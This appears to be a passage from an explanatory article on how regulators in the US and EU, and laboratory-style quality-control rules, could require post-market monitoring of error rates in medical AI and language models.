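US medical device manufacturers have to investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products. The FDA can also set monitoring conditions for a particular device. But it has no general rule requiring makers of AI devices to measure error rates on a schedule.

In draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA says manufacturers should "in general" have a plan to monitor performance after sale. The agency's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), published that September, asked how companies and hospitals measure performance in real use and what makes them investigate further. The FDA accepted answers until December 1 and said the request was not guidance or policy.

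The FDA then released another set of questions on August 18, 2026, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to generate text or images. The agency said the paper was not guidance and closed the comment period on October 19.

According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the paper suggests that manufacturers could periodically rerun a benchmark, have clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for declining performance. These closely resemble a control set, human grading and a control chart. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward.

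That exchange is risky unless the monitoring is compulsory and the regulator can act on the results. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for its ideas about monitoring after sale, and notes that in practice it has been reluctant to accept such exchanges for other devices. Formal policy may take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance documents several years later.

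### The EU's AI Act

European Union law imposes the clearest duty to monitor AI, but the duty doesn't apply in practice yet. Article 72 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as many medical devices and programs that screen job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyze data on these systems' performance "throughout their lifetime" (SpringLex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*, 2024).

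Monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, and the article sets no schedule or maximum error rate. Providers must describe their methods in a monitoring plan. Under the amended EU law, the European Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance and a template for these plans.

The Digital Omnibus amendments to the EU AI Act took effect in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cooley (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that stand-alone systems on the market before December 2, 2027, are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterward. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they were already on the market.

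Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the postponed parts as the first three sections of Chapter III, which include the rules that define a high-risk system. The duty to monitor in Article 72 is not postponed, but it covers no systems until those rules apply, so in effect it starts on the later dates.

Once the rules apply, hospitals too will have to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may be dangerous. Providers must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, and may face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue for breaking their main obligations.

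The dates for medical devices, including the one in 2028, could still change. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns that a pending reform of EU device law could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members earn money from testing products, so it has an interest in keeping the rules.

| | Status in December 2026 | Who monitors | What and how often | If performance fails |
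|---|---|---|---|---|
| College of American Pathologists, 2025 checklists | Binding on laboratories it accredits | Laboratory | Digital pathology, within its quality program | Correct the problem or risk losing accreditation |
| New York State Department of Health, 2026 standards | Binding on laboratories with a state permit; the AI note is guidance | Laboratory | Validation of slide scanning; no AI monitoring | Rescan the slide if the pathologist asks |
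| Royal College of Radiologists, guidance | Advice | A named person in the department | Use, workflow and accuracy; each department sets the schedule | Contact the supplier, check more cases or suspend the tool |
| FDA, 2025 request and 2026 paper | Questions and proposals | Nobody yet | No requirement | No requirement |
| US device law | Binding | Manufacturer | Complaints and serious harm, as they arise | Investigate, report and correct |
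| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Law, with effect from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider | Performance over the system's life; frequency depends on risk | Correct or withdraw the system; report serious incidents |
| ISO 24051-1 | Draft | Nobody yet | No requirement | No requirement |

### Who inspects a general language model

A patient who wants to know whether two drugs are safe together might ask a hospital pharmacist or a public chatbot. The pharmacist has a license, and inspectors can visit the hospital. The chatbot's supplier needs no comparable license and doesn't have to name a person responsible for the accuracy of the answers or keep control results for an inspector.

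Commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's authority, according to MedTech Dive. The agency has authorized more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that many developers are focusing on administrative tools and other products that don't count as devices. A hospital may therefore rely every day on a language model whose accuracy no regulator has reviewed.

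A further gap arises when a company builds a medical device on another company's model. Covington explains that the FDA would evaluate the finished device and hold its manufacturer responsible. The model's developer could submit information about the model to the FDA, but only voluntarily. If the developer later changes the model, the device manufacturer has to detect the change itself or have a contract that requires the developer to report it.

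The EU comes closer to laboratory inspection. Developers of general-purpose models have had some legal duties since August 2025, including documentation. The EU's AI Office can enter business premises, examine data and question staff to inspect systems that a company builds on its own model, with exceptions such as medical devices. However, this power only helps to enforce existing duties, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so inspectors would have no legal limit on its error rate to check.

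Users can't fill the gap by examining the product themselves. ADLM points out that hospitals may have little information about a system's training data, its limitations or changes made after they started using it. Laboratories can't see inside a sealed analyzer either, but they can test each new reagent lot before accepting it. For AI, notice of changes and the right to test them may therefore be more useful than access to the model's parameters.

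### The dispute over extending laboratory rules

Supporters such as ADLM and Raymond want to extend the existing laboratory system to AI. A new agency would need years to gain the experience that laboratories and their inspectors already have. Extending the system would also help settle who is responsible. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening".

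One objection is that quality control would take small sites too much time. The pharmacy in the earlier example needed about 200 hours to write its reference answers and grade the first runs. Spread over the first year, that is about 6 seconds per question for a hospital that asks the model 10,000 questions a month. For a clinic that asks 200 a month, it is 5 minutes per question, probably more time than the model saves.

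The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) supports strict safety rules for medical devices but calls certification too complex, slow and expensive, especially for small companies and for hospitals that write their own software. The association represents people who would benefit from lighter rules, but it has good reason to complain about the expense. Much of the work is the same however often a site uses the model, so each use costs more at sites that use it less.

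Shared control sets would reduce the cost, as would lighter rules for low-risk uses. CLIA already exempts the simplest tests from routine inspection. Similarly, a clinic that uses AI to draft appointment letters could register the tool and keep a log, and only tools that affect treatment would need full monitoring. Because thousands of clinics may use the same model, the supplier could also do more of the testing, and an outside body could check its results. ADLM warns that if health insurers pay only for an AI system's outputs, hospitals will have a reason to deploy it quickly and neglect oversight.

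Another worry is that a hospital could name a responsible person, write a monitoring plan and file a report every quarter without ever finding a wrong answer. Theranos shows that this can happen even under CLIA, since it had a certificate and a director. But inspectors also found the proof they needed in its records. The best protection is probably for inspectors to put some of their own test questions to the live system and compare the error rate with the one in the hospital's records.

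The strongest objection is that the rules are designed for stable instruments. CLIA's minimum of two controls a day makes sense for an analyzer that processes every sample in much the same way. But a language model that got 20% of answers wrong would still answer two daily control questions correctly on 64% of days. Lenz identifies a similar problem in FDA rules. They require a manufacturer to retest a device after changing its design, but a generative AI system's performance can decline without a design change.

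This is a good argument against copying the laboratory rules word for word, but not against the system of certificates, named directors and inspections. A rule for AI could specify what the monitoring must detect instead of how many controls to run. For example, it could require a 90% chance of detecting a doubled error rate within a week. The company that asks 400 fresh questions a day would meet this requirement, while a hospital that asks two a day would not.
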